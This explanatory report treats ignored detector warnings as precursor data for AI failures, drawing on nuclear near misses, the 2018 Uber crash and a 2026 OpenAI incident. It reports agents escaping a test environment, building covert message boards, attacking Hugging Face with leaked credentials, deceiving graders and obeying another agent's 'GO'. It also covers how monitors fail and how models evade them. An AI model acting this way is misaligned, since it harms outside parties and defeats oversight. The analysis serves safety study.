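# Using ignored internal warnings as precursor data for AI failures

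## What precursors, near misses and ignored warnings are

Precursor analysis is the study of events that could have led to an accident but did not. Nuclear regulators and airlines rely on it because their worst accidents are too rare to teach them much, and hospitals have adopted it too. Companies that run AI systems have similar material. Automated tools monitor their systems and raise an alarm when a prompt, an answer or an action looks dangerous, and sometimes nobody acts on the alarm. Records of those cases could show how AI accidents begin. For now this is mostly a proposal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The vocabulary and methods therefore come from those industries, and two events at American nuclear plants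 illustrate most of the terms.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a spurious signal in a control system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened, as designed. Over the next 40 seconds it received nine open and close signals, and after one of them it stuck open. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to the records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC later analysed the event in its precursor programme and gave the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit.

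Emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back, apparently because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. The rising level suggested that the circuit had plenty of water, but coolant was escaping through the stuck valve at the top of the tank. After about 20 minutes the crew shut a second valve, the block valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the leak had no serious consequences.

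Several engineers saw that the event could have been worse. One, at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in an internal memo that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, sent the manufacturer his own analysis that April and waited nine months for a reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned the other plants.

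On 28 March 1979 the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, and the operators believed it was shut. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. If the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

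### Accidents, precursors, barriers and near misses

Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, treat an accident as the end of a sequence. Something abnormal happens, the situation grows more hazardous step by step, and the result is injury, death or destruction. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible accident sequence. At Davis-Besse, the stuck valve and the missing relay were both precursors, though the missing relay had no effect until the valve had to close.

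Organizations differ in how broadly they define a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines one as any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. Others, including the nuclear regulator, count only events above some level of severity. The Academy's report cautions that a high threshold can miss dangerous events that nobody foresaw, while a low one can overwhelm the system with false alarms. It adds that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies, a category that seems to include AI.

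A barrier is anything that can stop a sequence of events before it causes harm. At Davis-Besse, the emergency cooling and the block valve were both barriers. For an AI system, a barrier might be a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a human reviewer, or the defences of another organisation whose computers the system reaches.

A near miss is a precursor that came close to harm before a remaining barrier, or plain chance, stopped it. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as an almost complete progression, one that a single further event would have turned into an accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, writes the relation as a kind of sum, which in plainer words than his runs:

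accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors

The minus sign means the mitigating factors are missing. Davis-Besse escaped because the exacerbating factor, full power, was absent and because a mitigating factor, the block valve, came into play after 20 minutes. Corcoran counts a precursor as a near miss when the absent factor was likely to be present, or when whatever prevented the harm was weak. His examples include a driver who runs a red light at a busy crossing and hits nobody, and a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone plant in the 1990s while the workers happened to be at lunch.

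On that test, Davis-Besse was probably a near miss, since power reactors normally run at far more than 9 percent power. Someone with more confidence in the block valve could disagree, though. Gnoni and Saleh accept that the line between a near miss and a lesser precursor is partly subjective.

### What counts as an ignored warning

A detector is any component that scores an AI system's inputs, internal states, reasoning, outputs or actions for danger. When the score passes a set threshold, the detector produces a flag. A protective action is a step that could prevent the harm the flag points to, if taken early enough. An ignored warning is a flag after which a protective action was available but nobody took one in time. The term doesn't imply that anyone was to blame or that the flag was right.

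Three Mile Island had a close equivalent. The plant's procedures required operators to shut the block valve if the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that limit for weeks before the accident, but the operators left the block valve open. If they had shut it, a relief valve that stuck open would not have leaked.

The definition excludes the engineers' memos because people wrote them and no instrument had crossed a threshold. This is a loss, since the memos were better warnings than the hot pipe. But it makes counting easier, because software can count flags, whereas a person has to read each memo and decide whether it was a warning.

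An invented case makes the edges of the definition easier to see. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, works inside a sandbox. A detector scores each command from 0 to 1 for signs of an attempt to escape the sandbox. The threshold is 0.80, and the protective action is to pause the agent.

A command that scores 0.79 falls below the threshold and produces no flag, so it can't count as an ignored warning, however dangerous it was. The cutoff is arbitrary. If an engineer raises it to 0.85, ignored warnings that scored below 0.85 disappear from the count, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. A count of ignored warnings therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

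Now suppose the score is 0.90, and a reviewer reads the flag, judges it harmless and closes it. This counts as an ignored warning, even if the reviewer was careful and correct. The label does group diligence with neglect, but nobody knows for certain at the time which dismissals were correct, and a log that left out every flag judged harmless would also leave out the reviewers' mistakes. Pausing the agent while the reviewer reads the flag would count as a protective action, but reading it alone does not.

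A flag can also go unread because, for instance, a program that merges repeated alerts has hidden it. It still counts as an ignored warning if the agent does not pause, because the score passed the threshold. Hiding the flag has the same practical effect on the agent as a higher threshold, but a hidden flag can leave a trace in the records, unlike one that was never raised.

The hardest case to classify is a flag that led to a response that could not help. Suppose the reviewer emails the agent's owner, who reads the email the next morning. If pausing the agent would have worked, this is an ignored warning, because an email that nobody reads in time is not a protective action. If the flag came after the agent had got out and done the damage, no protective action was available and the definition does not apply. The fault in that case is slow detection, not the response.

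### Flags, dangers and outcomes

Three separate facts about a flag are whether the danger was real, whether anyone took a protective action, and whether harm followed. They allow eight combinations. "Danger present" means that what the flag describes was really happening. In the invented case, it means that the agent was trying to leave the sandbox.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|
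| **Danger present, acted on** | Accident averted; a near miss if little else stood in the way | Accident in spite of the action |
| **Danger present, not acted on** | Ignored warning; a near miss if it came close to harm, otherwise a lesser precursor | Ignored warning, then an accident |
| **Danger absent, acted on** | False alarm, with the cost of a needless action | False alarm; the harm came from the action itself or from something unrelated |
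| **Danger absent, not acted on** | False alarm and ignored warning | False alarm and ignored warning; the harm had another cause |

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not present. If nobody acts on it, it is still an ignored warning, but it is not a near miss, because the danger was not real. An ignored warning about a real danger may not be a near miss either. If the agent tries to leave a sandbox that has no network connection and several further barriers around it, the attempt is a precursor worth recording, but it does not come close to causing harm. A near miss can also happen without an ignored warning, as when a reviewer pauses the agent at the last possible moment.

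The table does not cover dangers that no detector flagged, and there may be many of these. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The EU's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to those where harm has happened, and the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls potential dangers "AI hazards" instead of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts "near harm" events as incidents, including Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). California's SB 53 requires actual harm for most reportable events, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round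 monitoring, even if no harm results, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

### Why the records are attractive, and the difficulty with them

Accidents are hard to learn from because they are rare and give sparse data, because it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence in a single case, and because fights over liability may hide the causes (Tamuz, *Understanding Accident Precursors*, 2004). Precursors are much more common. Corcoran estimates that events at each level of severity, from infractions through near misses to accidents, are about ten times as common as those at the next level up, but he calls the evidence anecdotal, and the figure shouldn't be applied to AI. A precursor that ends harmlessly also provides information about what stopped it from becoming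 an accident. John Carroll, in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), calls every precursor a test of the system's defences.

Another advantage of AI flags over most of this material is that software can log them without anyone deciding to file a report. In older fields, that decision shapes the data. *The Opportunity of Precursors* (Bagian, 2004) reports that at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, close calls rose from 0.05 percent of reports under the old reporting system to 95 percent under a new one that emphasised them. Bagian warns that rates drawn from such reports are rates of reporting and may bear no relation to what happens in the hospitals.

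Automatic logging does not remove the problem, though, because most flags may be false. Most ignored warnings would then record only a detector's mistakes. A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and more than 100 went off early in the accident, with no way to pick out the ones that mattered. Bagian's department could have issued 100 safety alerts a day but chose to issue three or four a month because it feared that people would stop paying attention.

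Hindsight also makes it harder to judge how good a warning was, because the Babcock & Wilcox memo now looks prophetic. Bagian observes that in any large project people voice doubts at the last minute, and the manager who has to decide cannot know which of them will turn out to be right. Judging how good a warning the memo was in 1978 would require knowing how many equally worried memos came to nothing, and the usual accounts leave those out. A log of all ignored warnings would at least include them.

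A collection of ignored warnings would not be a fair sample of all warnings, because people choose which ones to ignore. A team that acts on its most alarming warnings ignores the mild ones, while an overworked team may ignore whichever came in last, so the same number of ignored warnings can reflect very different levels of danger.

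## How AI systems raise internal warnings and how often the warnings are right

The value of an ignored warning as data depends on the accuracy of the detector that raised it. The detector's hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for a warning raises both rates, and a detector that flags everything has both at 100 percent, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

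A warning's usefulness also depends on when the detector runs. AI companies usually run detectors in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers screen traffic live, slower ones recheck whatever the fast ones flagged, and others periodically scan stored logs. Only a live detector can stop an action before it happens. A delayed one can at best stop later actions, and a flag from last month's logs may come too late for any protective action.

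### Five kinds of detector

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | When it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifier | Prompts, answers or both | A score, often with an automatic block | Live |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A score for each word or answer | Live, or later on stored activations |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning, usually with its actions | A score or a written judgement | Minutes later, or afterwards on logs |
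| Tool-call reviewer | An action the model is about to take | Approval, a block or a question to the user | Live, before the action |
| Security alarm | Network traffic, logins, calls to services | An alert to the security team | Live or soon after |

Input and output classifiers are usually smaller models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one on the prompts and one on the answers of Anthropic's model Claude, then ran 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract forbidden information. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, presumably most of them to harmless requests.

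A classifier that looks at one message at a time misses danger that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a model writes short notes on worrying earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can read a later request in context. Safe responses across conversations improved by 52 percent in cases about harming others and by 39 percent in cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often responses are still unsafe.

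A probe is a small formula that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained one on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to detect deceptive answers. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. A probe detects the kinds of behaviour in its training examples and may miss other kinds of danger. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model can't run one.

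Reasoning monitors check the chain of thought, the text in which many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. The monitor is typically another large model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* but expected it to miss some misbehaviour. Published miss rates vary widely. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, a delayed monitor of AI agents at first missed 67 percent of planted attacks. After three rounds of improvement it missed 6 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*. In a later AISI study, reported by Faisal (2026) in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, a monitor that read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions missed 0.2 to 0.5 percent of successful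 harmful actions in standard tests, and up to 23 percent when the researchers prepared the attacks better. A miss rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the test, and may not carry over to real traffic.

Even a prompt warning may also fail to stop a run quickly. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Outsiders have a more basic problem because developers often keep the raw reasoning to themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning, and that several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default.

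A tool-call reviewer checks an action just before the agent carries it out. In OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model reviews each action that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, according to OpenAI's technical report. It would probably miss dangerous actions that need no special permission. For example, the agents built their first message board on a server that stored software packages, using a password OpenAI had given them, and such a reviewer might never have checked those steps.

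Security alarms, which predate AI agents, respond to effects such as a network scan or an odd pattern of logins, not to a model's intentions. This makes them hard to fool with words, but they often come late. OpenAI was not running its safety classifiers, tool-call reviewer or reasoning monitors on the evaluations behind the July incident, so the flags came from ordinary security tools. The first alarm in OpenAI's account came on 27 June, 46 days after an agent posted the first message to other agents.

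OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the reasoning monitors in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by August, and it had tuned the monitors in its retrospective reviews to behaviour it already knew about. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can tell how many harmless runs would have set off the same alert.

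### Why most flags can be false when the detector is good

Dangerous sessions are rare in most settings, so most flags can be false alarms even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its detector flags 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and 1 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 90 dangerous sessions and 9,999 safe ones, so only about 0.9 percent of its flags would be correct.

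| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, which is 0.9 percent, or about one in 112. The false-alarm rate of 1 percent is easy to misread here. It means that the detector flags 1 percent of harmless sessions, and it is quite compatible with 99 percent of flags being false. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of sessions that are dangerous, then:

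share of flags that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Raising the hit rate, h, to 100 percent only increases the share of correct flags to 1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent instead increases it to 47 percent. The detectors in the studies above perform similarly to the invented one. AISI's improved monitor caught 94 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the deception probe caught up to 99 percent at the same rate. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous, under 1 percent of either detector's flags would be right.

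This is one reason for the layers that Sidhu and colleagues describe. If a second detector with the same two rates rechecks the 10,089 flags, it keeps 81 of the true ones and about 100 of the false ones, so 45 percent of the remaining flags are right. However, nine more dangers are missed. These figures also depend on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since similar models probably flag the same sessions.

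How often a warning is right can depend more on the setting than on the detector. In a cybersecurity test designed to provoke dangerous behavior, 10 percent of sessions might be dangerous, and 91 percent of the same detector's flags would then be right. An ignored warning from such a test is much stronger evidence of danger than one from a chat service, even if both have the same score, and counting them together would hide this difference.

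A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per session or per command. A rate of 1 percent per session is tolerable for some purposes. But if an agent issues 200 commands in a session, a rate of 1 percent per command means that 87 percent of harmless sessions would contain at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. The unit isn't always clear in published rates. Alert fatigue, the habit of no longer reading alerts carefully, is understandable when there are a hundred false flags for each true one.

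### When the model recognises the danger and proceeds

The detectors described so far are outside the model or attached to it. A model may also internally represent a request or an action as harmful and still go ahead with it. Two studies from 2025 looked for this in model activations.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two "directions" in the activations of open chat models. A direction is a pattern that researchers can measure and artificially strengthen. One direction tracked whether an instruction was harmful, and the other tracked whether the model was about to refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made the models treat harmless instructions as harmful. When the researchers strengthened the refusal direction instead, the models tended to refuse without changing whether they treated the instruction as harmful. Training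 a model to accept harmful instructions hardly altered the harmfulness direction. Used as a detector, that direction performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to classify unsafe text, or better.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) measured a related signal at each step of a model's reasoning, using a probe trained to predict refusal. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high while the model was thinking about a harmful request, then fell sharply just before the answer began. The researchers traced part of the fall to a small set of attention heads, components that move information between words. Disabling 3 percent of these heads reduced the success rate of harmful requests to below 10 percent.

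The two results are consistent, but the first concerns a judgement that something is harmful, while the second concerns an inclination to refuse, which disappears late. Both come from experiments on open models, and neither shows how often a commercial agent in 2026 recognises a danger in the middle of a long task and continues anyway.

The July 2026 incident provides real cases of internal warnings, but doesn't show how often such warnings are right. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, that this was "arguably unauthorized" and that it could be risky. It ended the thought with "Yet goal solution" and continued the attack. A second agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The second agent treated this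 as authorization and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Other agents read the same message board and withdrew. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." OpenAI published a selection of such passages and did not count them, so it is unclear from them whether recognising the danger usually led an agent to stop. At least some agents recognised it and continued.

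Evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that in a test modelled on the incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set of tests, with every action simulated and Astra's cybersecurity classifiers turned off. A model can evidently do well on one version of the problem and badly on another. Both sets of tests measured what the models did, not whether they had recognised the danger first.

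### Does written reasoning count as a warning?

"Arguably unauthorized" is an unusually clear warning in the ordinary sense of the word. It is not a flag, because no reasoning monitor was running to score it. It is better treated as evidence about a precursor, the attack that was under way.

Under this definition, a developer that runs no monitors will have no ignored warnings, however alarming its models' reasoning is. That rewards developers for not monitoring, which is a good reason to report which systems had no monitor alongside any count of ignored warnings. Counting every sentence in which a model expresses concern as a warning would not solve the problem, because the base-rate arithmetic applies to sentences as well as scores. Words like "unauthorized" and "risky" must also appear in many harmless sessions, for instance when an agent considers a step and rejects it, but no one has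 published how often.

It's also uncertain how far a model's written reasoning explains its behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about the steps a model took from questions about why it gave a certain answer or behaved as it did. A monitor might do well on one kind and badly on the other. An agent's remark that an act is unauthorized shows that the idea came up, but not how much it influenced what the agent did next.

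A probe reading fits the term "internal warning" better in one respect, because it is already a score. If a developer runs the probe on live traffic and sets a threshold, a reading above the threshold is a flag, but a reading that researchers take months later from stored activations comes too late to be a warning. Neither reading proves that the model "knew", because the probe may be responding to the topic of the text. For example, it may score a history of chemical weapons as highly as a request to make them.

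### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Reasoning monitors depend on models putting their reasoning into words, and AISI's evidence suggests that the newest models need to do so less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) draws on tests the institute ran before models were released. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had predicted the general direction in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

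One experiment used mathematics problems to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested earlier. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics is a special case, but an agent that can solve such problems without written reasoning could presumably also weigh up a fairly complicated action without writing anything a monitor could read.

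AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models do this in normal use, without being told to.

In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT reached 32 percent. The 45 percent excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its test runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes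 that took the most complicated actions, so action monitoring still works where the barriers are strong enough to make escape complicated.

Researchers only partly understand why the reasoning is becoming less visible. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several suspected causes, including training that penalises what a monitor finds in the reasoning and accidental use of the reasoning in grading. Its experiments suggest that badly specified rewards are another cause.

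Models still write out some of their reasoning. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident were highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders, and Rein judged in October that current systems were still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. As models write down less, precursor data becomes harder to interpret, because a fall in flags from reasoning monitors could mean either that models have become safer or that they are recording less of their reasoning, and the log would look the same in both cases.

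*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to locate failures in reasoning monitoring. It divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and assigns an indicator to each. If several indicators deteriorate at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain marks where monitoring first failed. The method is still a proposal, and outsiders could use the indicators only if developers published them.

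## How a warning ends without action: four cases

A flag prevents nothing until a person or a program acts on it. When neither does, the log records the ignored warning but not why it was ignored. The right repair depends on the cause, so a better detector won't help a company whose reviewers never open their queue.

### Six steps from flag to action

In the earlier invented example of the agent in its sandbox, the protective action is pausing the agent. The detector has to raise a flag, and the flag has to reach someone who can pause the agent. That person has to see it, interpret it correctly and decide to act, and the pause has to take effect before the agent gets out. Each step can fail in its own way, and a reviewer can use the names of the failures as reason codes, which are short labels attached to each flag in a log.

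| Step | Reason code if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | **Not raised** | The escape attempt scores 0.79, or nobody has switched the detector on |
| Delivered | **Not delivered** | The flag goes into a log file and never reaches anyone who could pause the agent |
| Seen | **Not seen** | The flag sits unread in the reviewer's queue overnight |
| Interpreted | **Misread** | The reviewer mistakes the escape attempt for a routine software installation |
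| Decided | **Declined** | The reviewer understands what the agent is doing and lets it continue |
| Carried out in time | **Late** | The reviewer orders a pause, but the agent gets out first |

The division into six is a working convention, and someone could reasonably split the steps differently. The code "not raised" covers dangers that nobody flagged and that come to light some other way, usually in a later investigation. These cases belong in a separate count because there was no warning to ignore.

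"Misread" and "declined" differ in whether the reviewer would have correctly described what the agent was doing. If so, and the agent continues anyway, the code is "declined". This code implies no blame, because it covers a reviewer who correctly dismisses a false alarm as well as one who takes a bad risk. It also requires that someone considered that particular flag. If a standing rule held the flag back before anyone could consider it, the code is "not delivered", even though someone chose the rule.

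One flag can fail at several steps. The simplest policy is to code only the first failure, because it prevents a fair test of the later steps. An accident may involve several flags, each with its own code.

Outsiders can rarely assign these codes with confidence. In the OpenAI case that Rein mentions, the run continued for hours after a person began to review the flag. The reviewer may have misread the flag, decided not to act, or had no quick way to stop the run. The four cases below are better documented, though not equally well.

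### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, with one operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

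| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The software reclassified her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, always outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
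| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software recognised an emergency, and a one-second hold on braking began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ended, an audible alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software didn't treat her as a danger until 4.4 seconds later, 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This report counts the recognition of danger at 1.2 seconds as the flag, not the first detection at 5.6 seconds.

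Uber had deliberately built in the delay that followed. Whenever the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no alert during that second. When it ended, the software could brake hard only if braking within its set limits would avoid the collision completely. Braking within those limits could not avoid this collision, so the car only began to slow down.

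A rough calculation suggests that the one-second hold mattered. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the hold began. The Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph would stop in about 21 metres if the brakes took full effect instantly. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

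Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have done better, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 of them and cutting the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. After the crash, however, Uber made Volvo's system available while its own software was driving, so engineers could evidently overcome these problems.

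Having the cars brake earlier would have meant more needless emergency stops, and Uber had some reason to fear them. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. If even a few of those followed unnecessary braking, the concern about false alarms was reasonable. But that concern is a much weaker reason for not alerting the operator, because a false beep does far less harm than a false emergency stop, although too many beeps would have taught operators to ignore them.

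The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same road, a camera inside the car had recorded her looking down for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber could review such footage but rarely did, and it had stopped putting a second operator in its cars. The long glance was a precursor, but no detector was scoring the video, so it could not trigger a flag.

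The emergency flag is coded "not delivered" because a standing rule kept it from both the brakes and the operator for one second. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to use it.

### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

The warnings at OpenAI came over weeks, and several people looked into them. The first was an observation rather than a flag. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the agents' improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to that observation, which came a month before the first security alert and more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

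On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using a package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation run did not need to stop.

"Declined" seems the right code, though it is arguable. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, and the responders apparently didn't discover this until July. But they did know that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and were reaching into the network, which was enough to justify a pause.

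The agents' traffic grew so heavy that the server failed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to the administrator-level break-in. This time they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with the known weaknesses blocked, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

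The response to the 5 July warning promptly dealt with the compromised server, but it closed only one of the agents' ways out of their tests before putting them back to work. Whether anyone ignored the warning depends on whether the danger was the server or the agents' continued search for ways out. The second description fits the evidence better. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents given these tasks still had a reason to look for answers elsewhere, whether or not the server was secure.

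The 5 July warning is therefore coded "misread". OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May. The 5 July warning was misread partly because what people had learned from earlier warnings had not reached those leaders.

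Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, another OpenAI security alert went off for unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. By 20 July, investigators had connected this activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations.

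OpenAI acted on the 19 July alert, so it is not an ignored warning. The alert came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it was still useful because agents were gaining control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure that day.

OpenAI did not run reasoning monitors on these evaluations, partly because it had aimed such monitoring mainly at internal coding work, not research runs. It had also disabled some safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full capabilities. That justifies switching off a classifier that blocks the model's actions, but not going without a monitor that only reads the reasoning and alerts a person, since such a monitor doesn't affect the model's performance.

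OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. A plausible explanation is that hacking alerts look normal during a hacking test. Responders could always attribute the alerts to the test, and they would have been partly right. They seem to have let the run continue unless they had a reason to stop it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI has since reversed this presumption and requires a reason to let a run continue.

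Stopping the run in June would have wasted some computing time and delayed the measurement of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company has published no estimate of this loss, but it was surely small compared with what followed. OpenAI had to rebuild the compromised cluster, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity. The comparison is a little unfair to the on-call staff, who had to consider what would be lost by stopping for every alert of this kind. The number of similar alerts that had turned out to be harmless is unknown.

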